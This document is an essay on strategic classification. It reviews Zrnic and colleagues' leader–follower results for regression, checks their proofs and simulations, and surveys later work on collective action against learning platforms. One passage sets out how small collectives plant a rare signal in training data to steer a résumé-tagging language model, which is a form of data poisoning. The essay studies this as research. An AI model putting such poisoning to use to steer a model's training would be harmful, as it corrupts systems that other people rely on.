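The same argument explains both of the paper's propositions. For any fixed model, the move that helps the agents most is also the one that hurts the decision-maker most. Suppose the college follows. It could always deploy $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}$, the model it would have chosen as leader, and the worst that applicants could then do is what they would have done as followers. Its best response can only improve on that:

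$$L(\mu_{\mathrm{SE}},\theta_{\mathrm{BR}}(\mu_{\mathrm{SE}})) \;\le\; L(\mu_{\mathrm{SE}},\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}) \;\le\; \max_\mu L(\mu,\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}) \;=\; \mathrm{SR}_L(\theta_{\mathrm{SE}})$$

Zrnic and colleagues introduce the idea with zero-sum games, where one side's loss is the other's gain. In these games, following is never worse than leading, and it is strictly better if the game has no Nash equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors without randomising. The regression games aren't zero-sum, so the agents can gain as well.

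The agents do at least as well by leading because the equilibrium when the decision-maker leads is also a Nash equilibrium. With $B = 2$, applicants move by 2 when the weight is 0.2, and 0.2 is also the best weight against applicants who have moved by 2. If the agents lead, they can make the same move, and the decision-maker will respond with the same model. That leaves the agents no worse off, and they may have a better move available.

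It is a standard result that a leader never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) states it for smooth two-player games in which the follower always has a unique best response, and adds that the follower may or may not prefer simultaneous play. Uniqueness matters because a follower with several equally good responses might choose one that hurts the leader. *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) notes that in some games with such ties, the leader's worst outcome can fall below a Nash payoff. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a version that covers games with ties by comparing the range of the leader's equilibrium payoffs with the range of Nash payoffs. They also find that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

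### Logistic regression

The second example is closer to the spam filter. Each person has a label of 1 or 0, and only those with label 0, such as spammers, manipulate their features. They all shift by the same $\mu$, again of length at most $B$. The model gives each person a score $x^\top\theta$, which is the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) that the label is 1. The decision-maker's loss on a record is

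$$\ell(z;\theta) = -y\,x^\top\theta + \log\!\big(1+e^{x^\top\theta}\big)$$

The agents' loss is again $R(\mu,\theta) = -\mu^\top\theta$. Proposition 4.2 states that neither side does worse when the agents lead, whatever the distribution of the original data. Unlike Proposition 4.1, it gives no formula for the gap, which is zero in some cases.

Shifting label-0 people by $\mu$ adds $\mu^\top\theta$ to their scores, and the decision-maker's loss grows with these scores. The agents' best response, a move of length $B$ in the direction of $\theta$, raises these scores the most, so it is also the worst case for the decision-maker.

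To show that the agents do at least as well when they lead, Zrnic and colleagues prove that $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}$ is a best response to the agents' best response to it. At $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}$, the gradient of $\mathrm{SR}_L$, which allows for the agents' reaction, equals the gradient of $L$ with the agents' move held fixed. If the first is zero, so is the second. Since $L$ is convex in $\theta$, a zero gradient means that $\theta_{\mathrm{SE}}$ minimises the loss against that move. The agents can then make the same move as leaders and get the same result.

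This proof has a small gap. $\mathrm{SR}_L$ contains the term $B\|\theta\|$, which has a kink at $\theta = 0$, so the gradient doesn't exist if the best model is $\theta = 0$. The best model can be zero when manipulation is easy enough to make the features useless. In the paper's simulated data, the two groups are bell curves centred on $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, and a share $p$ of people have label 1. The best model for this data is zero once $(1-p)B \ge \|\alpha\|$. In the first version of the paper, from June 2021, Zrnic and colleagues proved the proposition only for data of this kind with $B \le \|\alpha\|$, which rules the problem out whenever $p$ is above zero. They dropped the condition in the later version without treating $\theta = 0$ separately.

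The proposition is still true. If the decision-maker leads with $\theta = 0$, the agents gain nothing. When the agents lead, they can do equally well by staying where they are, so leading can't leave them worse off. The argument for the decision-maker's half of the proposition doesn't use the gradient.

### The missing intercept

Neither model has an intercept, the constant that regression normally adds to every prediction. This omission is strange in the linear example, where everyone's features shift by the same amount, so every prediction is too high by the same amount. An ordinary college would notice that the average score had risen by one point and subtract it. Without an intercept, the college in the example can correct for the shift only by giving the test less weight, which also discards real information about applicants.

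The following calculation is not in the paper. If the decision-maker predicts $x^\top\theta + b$, its loss becomes

$$L(\mu,\theta,b) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac12\|\beta-\theta\|^2 + \frac12(\mu^\top\theta+b)^2$$

If the decision-maker leads, it can use the true weights $\theta = \beta$ and set $b = -B\|\beta\|$, which cancels the move the agents will make. If the agents lead, the decision-maker sees their move first, then uses the same weights and sets $b = -\mu^\top\beta$. Either way, its loss is $\sigma^2/2$, the lowest possible, and the agents' average prediction doesn't rise. In the $B = 2$ example, the losses above noise of 0.40 and 0.25 both fall to zero.

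The agents may still benefit from leading. When the decision-maker leads, the agents have to move the full distance just to avoid falling behind. When the agents lead, they get the same average prediction whether or not they move, so they stay put if moving takes any effort. The decision-maker, however, no longer benefits from the reversal.

This makes the linear example much weaker evidence about real systems, since almost everyone who runs a regression includes an intercept or recentres the data. The logistic example is less open to this objection because only label-0 people move in it. Their movement brings the two groups closer together, and adding a constant can't undo that.

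### The simulations

Zrnic and colleagues also simulated both orders of play for logistic regression. They drew 100 synthetic records from the two bell curves described above and ran 50,000 epochs for each setting. The slower player used the trial-and-error method and the faster one used gradient descent, so the runs also tested whether these methods reach the expected equilibria, which the team calculated numerically for comparison.

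In the first set, agents had one feature and a movement limit, as in Proposition 4.2. The groups were centred on 2 and $-2$, and the faster player made $\tau = 200$ updates per epoch. In the second set, agents had two features and could move as far as they liked, but paid for it:

$$R(\mu,\theta) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\mu\|^2 - \mu^\top\theta$$

Here the groups were centred on $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1.5, -1.5)$, with $\tau = 100$.

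| Setting | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement limit, $B = 2$ | Both prefer agents to lead | Both prefer agents to lead | No gap |
| Movement limit, $B = 1$ | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Movement cost, $\lambda = 1$ | Both prefer agents to lead | Both prefer agents to lead | Both prefer agents to lead |
| Movement cost, $\lambda = 20$ | Smaller gap | Smaller gap | No gap |

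The gap is largest where manipulation is easy and most people have a reason to manipulate. A separate comparison of the equilibria over a range of $B$ and $p$, using 1,000 samples, gave the same pattern. Having the decision-maker lead was not better in any setting.

Even where the equilibria coincide, Zrnic and colleagues report that both sides generally did better over a finite run when the agents led. This is weaker evidence because some of the difference may come from the step sizes, which they set separately for each order of play. In the movement-limit runs, they used three different step sizes for a leading decision-maker, depending on $p$. The runs are also extremely long. If agents adapted once a week, 50,000 epochs of 200 agent updates would take about 190,000 years.

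The movement-cost results come only from simulation, because neither half of the earlier proof applies. Agents with a movement cost stop before doing the decision-maker as much damage as they could, so their best response is no longer the decision-maker's worst case. The decision-maker's equilibrium is also no longer a Nash equilibrium, because a leader can now discourage movement by using smaller weights.

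### What the manipulators are assumed to want

The logistic results also depend on how the agents value their scores. Their loss $-\mu^\top\theta$ counts only the points they gain by moving, not the score they started with. For a fixed model this makes no difference, since the starting score is a constant. But when the agents lead, their move changes the model, which changes their starting score. A spammer who counts only the points gained would welcome a filter that gives all spam a very low score, provided that rewriting an email raises its score a lot.

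Again, the following check is not in the paper. In the simulations with $B = 2$, label-0 people start at $-2$ on average, so after moving by $\mu$ their average score is $\theta(\mu-2)$. The decision-maker's best response always has a positive $\theta$ here, so this score is negative unless they move the full distance of 2. Agents who want a high average score will therefore move by 2 when they lead, as they do when they follow, and the gap at $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$ disappears. Proposition 4.2 still holds, with equality.

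A movement cost can reverse the preference. The next table uses the second simulation's setting with $\lambda = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, but with an intercept and unlimited data. The agents' payoff is what they value minus their movement cost, so higher is better.

| What label-0 people value | Who leads | Decision-maker's loss | Agents' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained by moving | Decision-maker | 0.24 | 0.82 |
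| Points gained by moving | Agents | 0.19 | 3.00 |
| Average score received | Decision-maker | 0.24 | −2.72 |
| Average score received | Agents | 0.33 | −4.50 |

With the paper's objective, both sides still prefer the agents to lead, so the intercept alone doesn't remove the effect. But if the agents care about the score they actually receive, both sides prefer the decision-maker to lead. The decision-maker then keeps its weights small to discourage manipulation, which saves the agents effort and gives them less extreme scores. If it follows instead, it fits the data as sharply as it can, and the agents have to move much further to blur the difference between the groups.

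Real spammers want clicks rather than log-odds, so it isn't obvious which objective describes them best. A platform would need to know this before using the result, because the objective determines whether it should retrain quickly or slowly. Zrnic and colleagues note that they studied only linear and logistic regression with linear agent utilities, and they call for general conditions under which leading or following is preferable.

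Results from a different kind of model also suggest caution about fast retraining. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models a population of lenders, who can set a low, medium or high bar, and a population of applicants. Unqualified applicants can either fake their information with little effort or put in more effort to become qualified, and strategies spread when they do better than average. Couto and colleagues find that faster retraining can lead to states where gaming by unqualified applicants prevails. The 2021 examples can't show whether fast retraining discourages people from making real improvements, because outcomes and labels never change in them and so nobody can become qualified.

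## 2022 to 2026: can many separate users act as one leader?

The 2021 model treats the whole population as one player. Its most concrete evidence that users lead is that ride-hailing drivers coordinate to log off together and trigger surge pricing. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) used interviews and forum data to identify ways Uber drivers regain control from the company's algorithms. A University of Warwick statement from August 2017 describes a study they conducted with Ola Henfridsson, based on interviews in New York and London and 1,012 posts on UberPeople.net. "Guys stay logged off until surge," one driver wrote. When another warned that Uber would notice, the first replied that it already happened every week.

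The posts don't show how much fares rose or how many drivers logged back on early. A driver who logs off alone loses fares without changing the price.

### The temptation to break ranks

The next table, which is not in the 2021 paper, illustrates the problem using the college example with a movement budget of 2. It gives the gain of one applicant who is too small a part of the data to affect the college's weight on the test. That weight is 0.5 if everyone else moves by 1 and 0.2 if everyone else moves by 2.

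| One applicant's move | Everyone else moves 1 | Everyone else moves 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Each applicant does better by moving by 2, whatever the others do, so applicants who act separately end up at 0.40. This is the free-rider problem, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to the economist Mancur Olson and lists among the known obstacles to collective action against algorithms.

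A partial agreement doesn't help much either. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of applicants agree to move by $a$ and the rest move by 2. The college's weight is then $1/(1+\alpha a^2+4(1-\alpha))$, and a similar calculation shows that members gain the most at $a = \sqrt{(5-4\alpha)/\alpha}$, or at the limit of 2 if that is smaller. If fewer than 62.5 per cent of applicants join, members do best by moving by 2 like everyone else. If 80 per cent join, members move by 1.5 and gain 0.42, while outsiders gain 0.56.

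### Small groups that plant a signal

Two of the 2021 authors, Mazumdar and Zrnic, later studied coordination directly. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) describe their work as a reversal of strategic classification and cite the 2021 paper as a recent case of users anticipating the firm. One person on a large platform supplies a negligible share of the training data, so they study collectives. A collective is a share $\alpha$ of the population whose members all alter their data by an agreed rule, and the firm trains on the mixture of altered and unaltered data. The critical mass is the smallest $\alpha$ that reaches a chosen level of success.

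In their main strategy, members plant a signal. Each adds a rare mark to their data, such as unusual formatting in a résumé, and pairs it with the label they want the model to learn. Success $S(\alpha)$ is the chance that a person from the original population receives that label once the mark is added to their features. Against a firm that classifies optimally,

$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

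where $\xi$ is how often the mark occurs naturally and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the original data favor some other label. If one record in a thousand has the mark already, a collective of 1 per cent succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. Members who can't change their labels can still plant a signal if enough of them have the desired label already, but they need a larger collective.

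Hardt and colleagues tested this in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that tagged résumés with IT skills, using almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. Members achieved near-perfect success by altering fewer than a hundred résumés when they could change both text and labels. When they could change only the text, they needed to alter a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to steer. So were models trained on data with many random labels, because those labels weakened the signals competing with the planted one.

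A planted signal needs fewer participants than the applicants' restraint, which brings no benefit until 62.5 per cent of them take part. The signal uses a part of the data that almost nobody else touches, so a few records dominate there, while restraint has to outweigh what outsiders are doing to the same test score. Small collectives can therefore lead, but this doesn't mean they could bring about the outcome in the 2021 regression examples.

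A real collective also has to choose its strategy without seeing everyone's data. Etienne Gauthier, Francis Bach and Michael I. Jordan, in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), work out what members can infer about their chances of success from their own pooled data and the total number of people on the platform. Several groups may also try to steer one model at once. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) gives a first theory of this case, in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

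### Outguessing other users

People who can't coordinate may still try to think ahead. A job applicant might avoid a popular keyword because she expects the screening model to stop rewarding it once everyone uses it. In *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*, Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) ask whether thinking ahead helps. They present their framework as connecting strategic classification and collective action, and describe the 2021 paper as related work that departs from the usual setup by having the population lead.

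They borrow level-k thinking from behavioral economics. A level-0 user leaves her data alone. A level-1 user best-responds to the deployed model, as in ordinary strategic classification. A level-2 user assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out which model the platform would train on their data, and best-responds to that one. In general, if $D_{k-1}(\theta)$ is the data that level-$(k-1)$ users would produce under model $\theta$, and $A$ is the platform's training procedure, a level-$k$ user with utility $u$ chooses

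$$h_\theta^{(k)}(z) = \arg\max_{z'}\; u\big(z',\, A(D_{k-1}(\theta))\big)$$

If a share $\alpha_k$ of users reason at level $k$, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

$$\sum_{k\ge1}\alpha_k\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}$$

The constants and the condition $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$ are the same as in performative prediction. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma = 0.5$, the factor is 0.5 per round when everyone is at level 1 and 0.25 when everyone is at level 2. After five rounds, at most about 3 per cent of the original distance remains at level 1 and about 0.1 per cent at level 2.

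Both populations reach the same model and get the same utility from it. At a stable point, the model that a level-2 user predicts is the one already in place, so predicting it gives the user no advantage. Zhu and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a credit-scoring simulation where applicants could alter three of ten features, including their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged faster as the share of level-2 users rose from 10 to 90 per cent, but always to the same equilibrium.

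The college example violates the condition on $\varepsilon$ when there are two or more tests and the movement budget $B$ is above 1. The following calculation, which is not in either paper, shows the effect. Suppose the college's weights lean slightly more towards mathematics than the true ones do. Applicants then shift their coaching towards mathematics, and the college overcorrects towards the other test. Each round multiplies a small error in the direction of the weights by about $-B^2$. With $B = 2$, an error of 1 degree becomes about 4 degrees the other way, then 15, then 38, after which the weights keep swinging to roughly 38 degrees on either side of the true direction. Applicants gain about 0.32 after each refit, less than the 0.40 at the selfish fixed point, which they never reach. Level-2 reasoning makes this worse, since it multiplies small errors by about 16 per round.

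### What coordination is worth

Zhu and colleagues next let the whole population, which knows how the platform will retrain, choose one strategy together. This makes the population a Stackelberg leader, as in the reactive half of the 2021 model. The benefit of coordination is $U(h^\sharp)-U(h^*)$, where $U$ is average utility after the platform retrains, $h^\sharp$ is the best joint strategy and $h^*$ is the selfish strategy. In the college example, the benefit is $0.50-0.40 = 0.10$.

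The benefit is zero if the two sides want exactly opposite things, because users lose as much by distorting their own data as they gain by steering the model. It is also zero if they want the same thing, since selfish users then already do what is best for the group. This second result holds only when there is a unique stable point. If there are several, two sides that share a goal can get stuck at a poor one, and coordination would help them leave it.

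Between these extremes the benefit can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a platform learns to predict labels from features, and users can misreport their labels but not their features. They want the predictions to follow some function $g(x)$ instead of the truth. A user's label doesn't affect her own prediction, so selfish users report honestly. If everyone reports $g(x)$, the platform learns $g$, and the benefit is the average squared gap between $g(x)$ and the honest prediction. For example, sellers could all report inflated sales to make a pricing tool suggest higher prices. Unlike the applicants, a seller gains nothing by reporting honestly when the others don't, though she also loses nothing.

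For the general case, Zhu and colleagues bound the benefit by $\Phi^2/(2\gamma)$, where

$$\Phi = \Big\langle \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D^*}[\nabla_\theta u(z,\theta^*)],\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D^\sharp}[\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta^*)]\Big\rangle_{H^{-1}}$$

The first expression is the direction in which users would like the model to move from the selfish equilibrium $\theta^*$. The second measures how strongly the collective's data would push the model away from $\theta^*$. The inner product weights directions by the inverse curvature $H^{-1}$ of the platform's loss, so directions in which the loss is nearly flat count for more, because a small change in the data moves the model far along them. If the inner product is zero, coordination gains nothing. The bound assumes that mixing two strategies mixes their data in proportion, and that $U$ is $\gamma$-strongly concave in the strategy parameters $\eta$.

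The printed bound lacks a factor. Measuring $\eta$ in different units changes $\gamma$ but neither $\Phi$ nor the benefit, so the inequality can't hold in every choice of units. The proof applies strong concavity along the line between the two strategies, where the constant is $\gamma\|\eta^\sharp-\eta^*\|^2$, and the bound should therefore be

$$U(h^\sharp)-U(h^*) \;\le\; \frac{\Phi^2}{2\gamma\,\|\eta^\sharp-\eta^*\|^2}$$

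The paper's worked example shows the difference. Each user reports one corner of an equilateral triangle, and the platform publishes the average. Users want the average to be near two particular corners and also near their own report. If reports are spread evenly, the average is at the center and nobody gains by switching. If everyone uses only the two favored corners, the average moves to the midpoint between them. With corners at distance 1 from the center, the benefit is 0.75. The definitions give $\Phi = -1$ and $\gamma = 3$, so the printed formula caps the benefit at only 0.17, while the corrected one caps it at 1. Zhu and colleagues also arrive at 1, but they use twice the value of $\Phi$ that their definition gives. $\Phi$ plays the same role in the corrected formula.

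### When only some users join

Zhu and colleagues derive a test of whether a collective with a fixed strategy would raise its members' average utility by recruiting more members. The test compares the direction in which members want the model to move with the direction in which their data push it. At a given size, the test gives the same answer if the collective can choose the best strategy for that size.

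Collectives also make the system more stable. If a share $\alpha$ of users follow a fixed strategy and the rest react selfishly, the factor per round falls to $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, because only the selfish users respond to each new model. In the college example with $B = 2$, the multiplier on small errors becomes $-4(1-\alpha)$, so the swings die out when more than three quarters of applicants keep their coaching in the agreed direction.

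Larger collectives are not always better off. In one credit-scoring simulation, members wanted the opposite of what the lender wanted and could misreport one feature, either age or number of dependents. They did best when the collective was tiny, because their misreporting barely changed the model, and their average utility fell as the group grew. In another simulation, members wanted the lender to deploy a particular target model. Zhu and colleagues tuned three strategies to collectives of 30, 50 and 80 per cent. Each strategy worked best at about its intended size, and larger collectives pushed the model past the target. The researchers had chosen a target that all three strategies could reach, so the experiment tests the effect of size, not whether a real group could find such a strategy.

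A third simulation varied how much the two sides' goals differed. $\Phi$ tracked the benefit of coordination and correctly predicted which of the two features gave the collective more leverage, although the assumptions behind the bound didn't hold in this simulation.

### Leading a personalised algorithm

Some algorithms adapt to each user separately, which gives one person more influence. A driver in the Warwick study disliked Uber's shared rides and ignored every request for them. "After about 2-3 days of ignoring them you will not receive anymore," he wrote.

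*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this kind of steering on a platform that recommends content to maximise engagement. One item is tempting and holds people longer, while the other is more rewarding to some of them. A user decides deliberately whether to engage, but impulse determines for how long. If she wants the rewarding item, she can refuse the tempting one until the algorithm learns her type, but each time she gives up the smaller reward the tempting item would have given her.

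Where most other users make the tempting item the algorithm's default, refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

$$\text{horizon} \;>\; \frac{r_b}{r_b-r_a}$$

Here $r_b$ is her reward from the better item and $r_a$ is her reward from the tempting one. If these are 10 and 8, she must plan over more than 5 interactions. If they are 10 and 9, she must plan over more than 10. A user with a shorter horizon accepts the tempting item every time, which serves the algorithm's objective even though she formally leads.

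A button that lets her signal disinterest for a slightly lower payoff shortens the horizon, because she can reveal her type without refusing the tempting item every time. With rewards of 10 and 8, a tempting item that holds her twice as long, and a click that lowers her payoff by 1, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5.

The 2021 conditions leave out this loss from waiting because they are based on agents' average long-run loss. But Shirali's model doesn't fully avoid the coordination problem. Its leaders are types of user rather than individuals, so everyone with the same interests follows the same strategy, and the algorithm knows that strategy.

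### When both sides learn

Splitting the population into separate people also makes it harder to define what it means for them to learn well. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, point out that regret normally compares a learner with the best fixed action. But in strategic classification, each new person has different options because they start with different features, and the number of possible actions may be infinite. The 2021 model avoids this problem by giving the whole population one fixed set of actions.

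Shao and colleagues mainly study people who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones that discounts older classifiers by a factor $\gamma$ per round. Hiding the classifier can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$, because people keep responding to rules that no longer apply. Their remedy is to keep each classifier until it has made a set number of mistakes, 12 in this example, so that people's impressions catch up, much like the proactive decision-maker's long epochs. Against some other learners, who usually pick what would have done best on average but sometimes err, the decision-maker can keep making mistakes forever, even when a perfect classifier exists.

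A population that did act as one player would make leading difficult in a different way, because it could respond badly to today's model on purpose to get a better one later. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, start from a known result in pricing that a seller facing one patient, strategic buyer can't earn more by learning from the buyer's purchases than by keeping the best fixed price. They prove that pricing is unusual in this respect, since in randomly generated games the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. Their leader knows how likely each type is and commits in advance to how it will use what it learns, whereas the decision-maker in the 2021 paper starts without knowing the agents' loss.

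The 2021 proactive result assumes that agents do well against each model while it is in place, which rules out such deception. This assumption is more plausible for thousands of separate users than for one organised group, because a lone user cannot influence the next model and so has no reason to accept a worse result now. But this lack of influence also makes it harder for separate users to lead.

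### Who gets to be slower?

In the 2021 model, only the decision-maker chooses how quickly it updates. Zrnic and colleagues note that if agents can choose this too, the two sides first play a "meta-game" over who leads. If both want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and they may never interact.

The paper's regression examples avoid this contest because neither side does worse when the agents lead. The contest does arise in the spam example if the provider only wants to minimise clicks. Spammers get 1,200 clicks a week when they follow and 800 when they lead, so both sides want to follow, and each has a reason to speed up.

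Economists Jonathan Hamilton and Steven Slutsky studied a similar choice in a 1990 model. Two firms first choose whether to act early or late, and they act simultaneously if they choose the same date. If the college and a united body of applicants played this game with $B = 2$, the applicants would have reason to go early and the college to go late, because acting simultaneously would leave both sides as badly off as when the college leads. The 1990 game has an earliest date, so two firms that both want to lead end up acting together. Update speeds have no such limit, because either side can always wait longer between updates.

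Separate users can't compete with the platform to lead unless they coordinate first. One driver who reconsiders his habits only once a month doesn't slow the population's overall response, and the platform can keep adjusting to everyone else.
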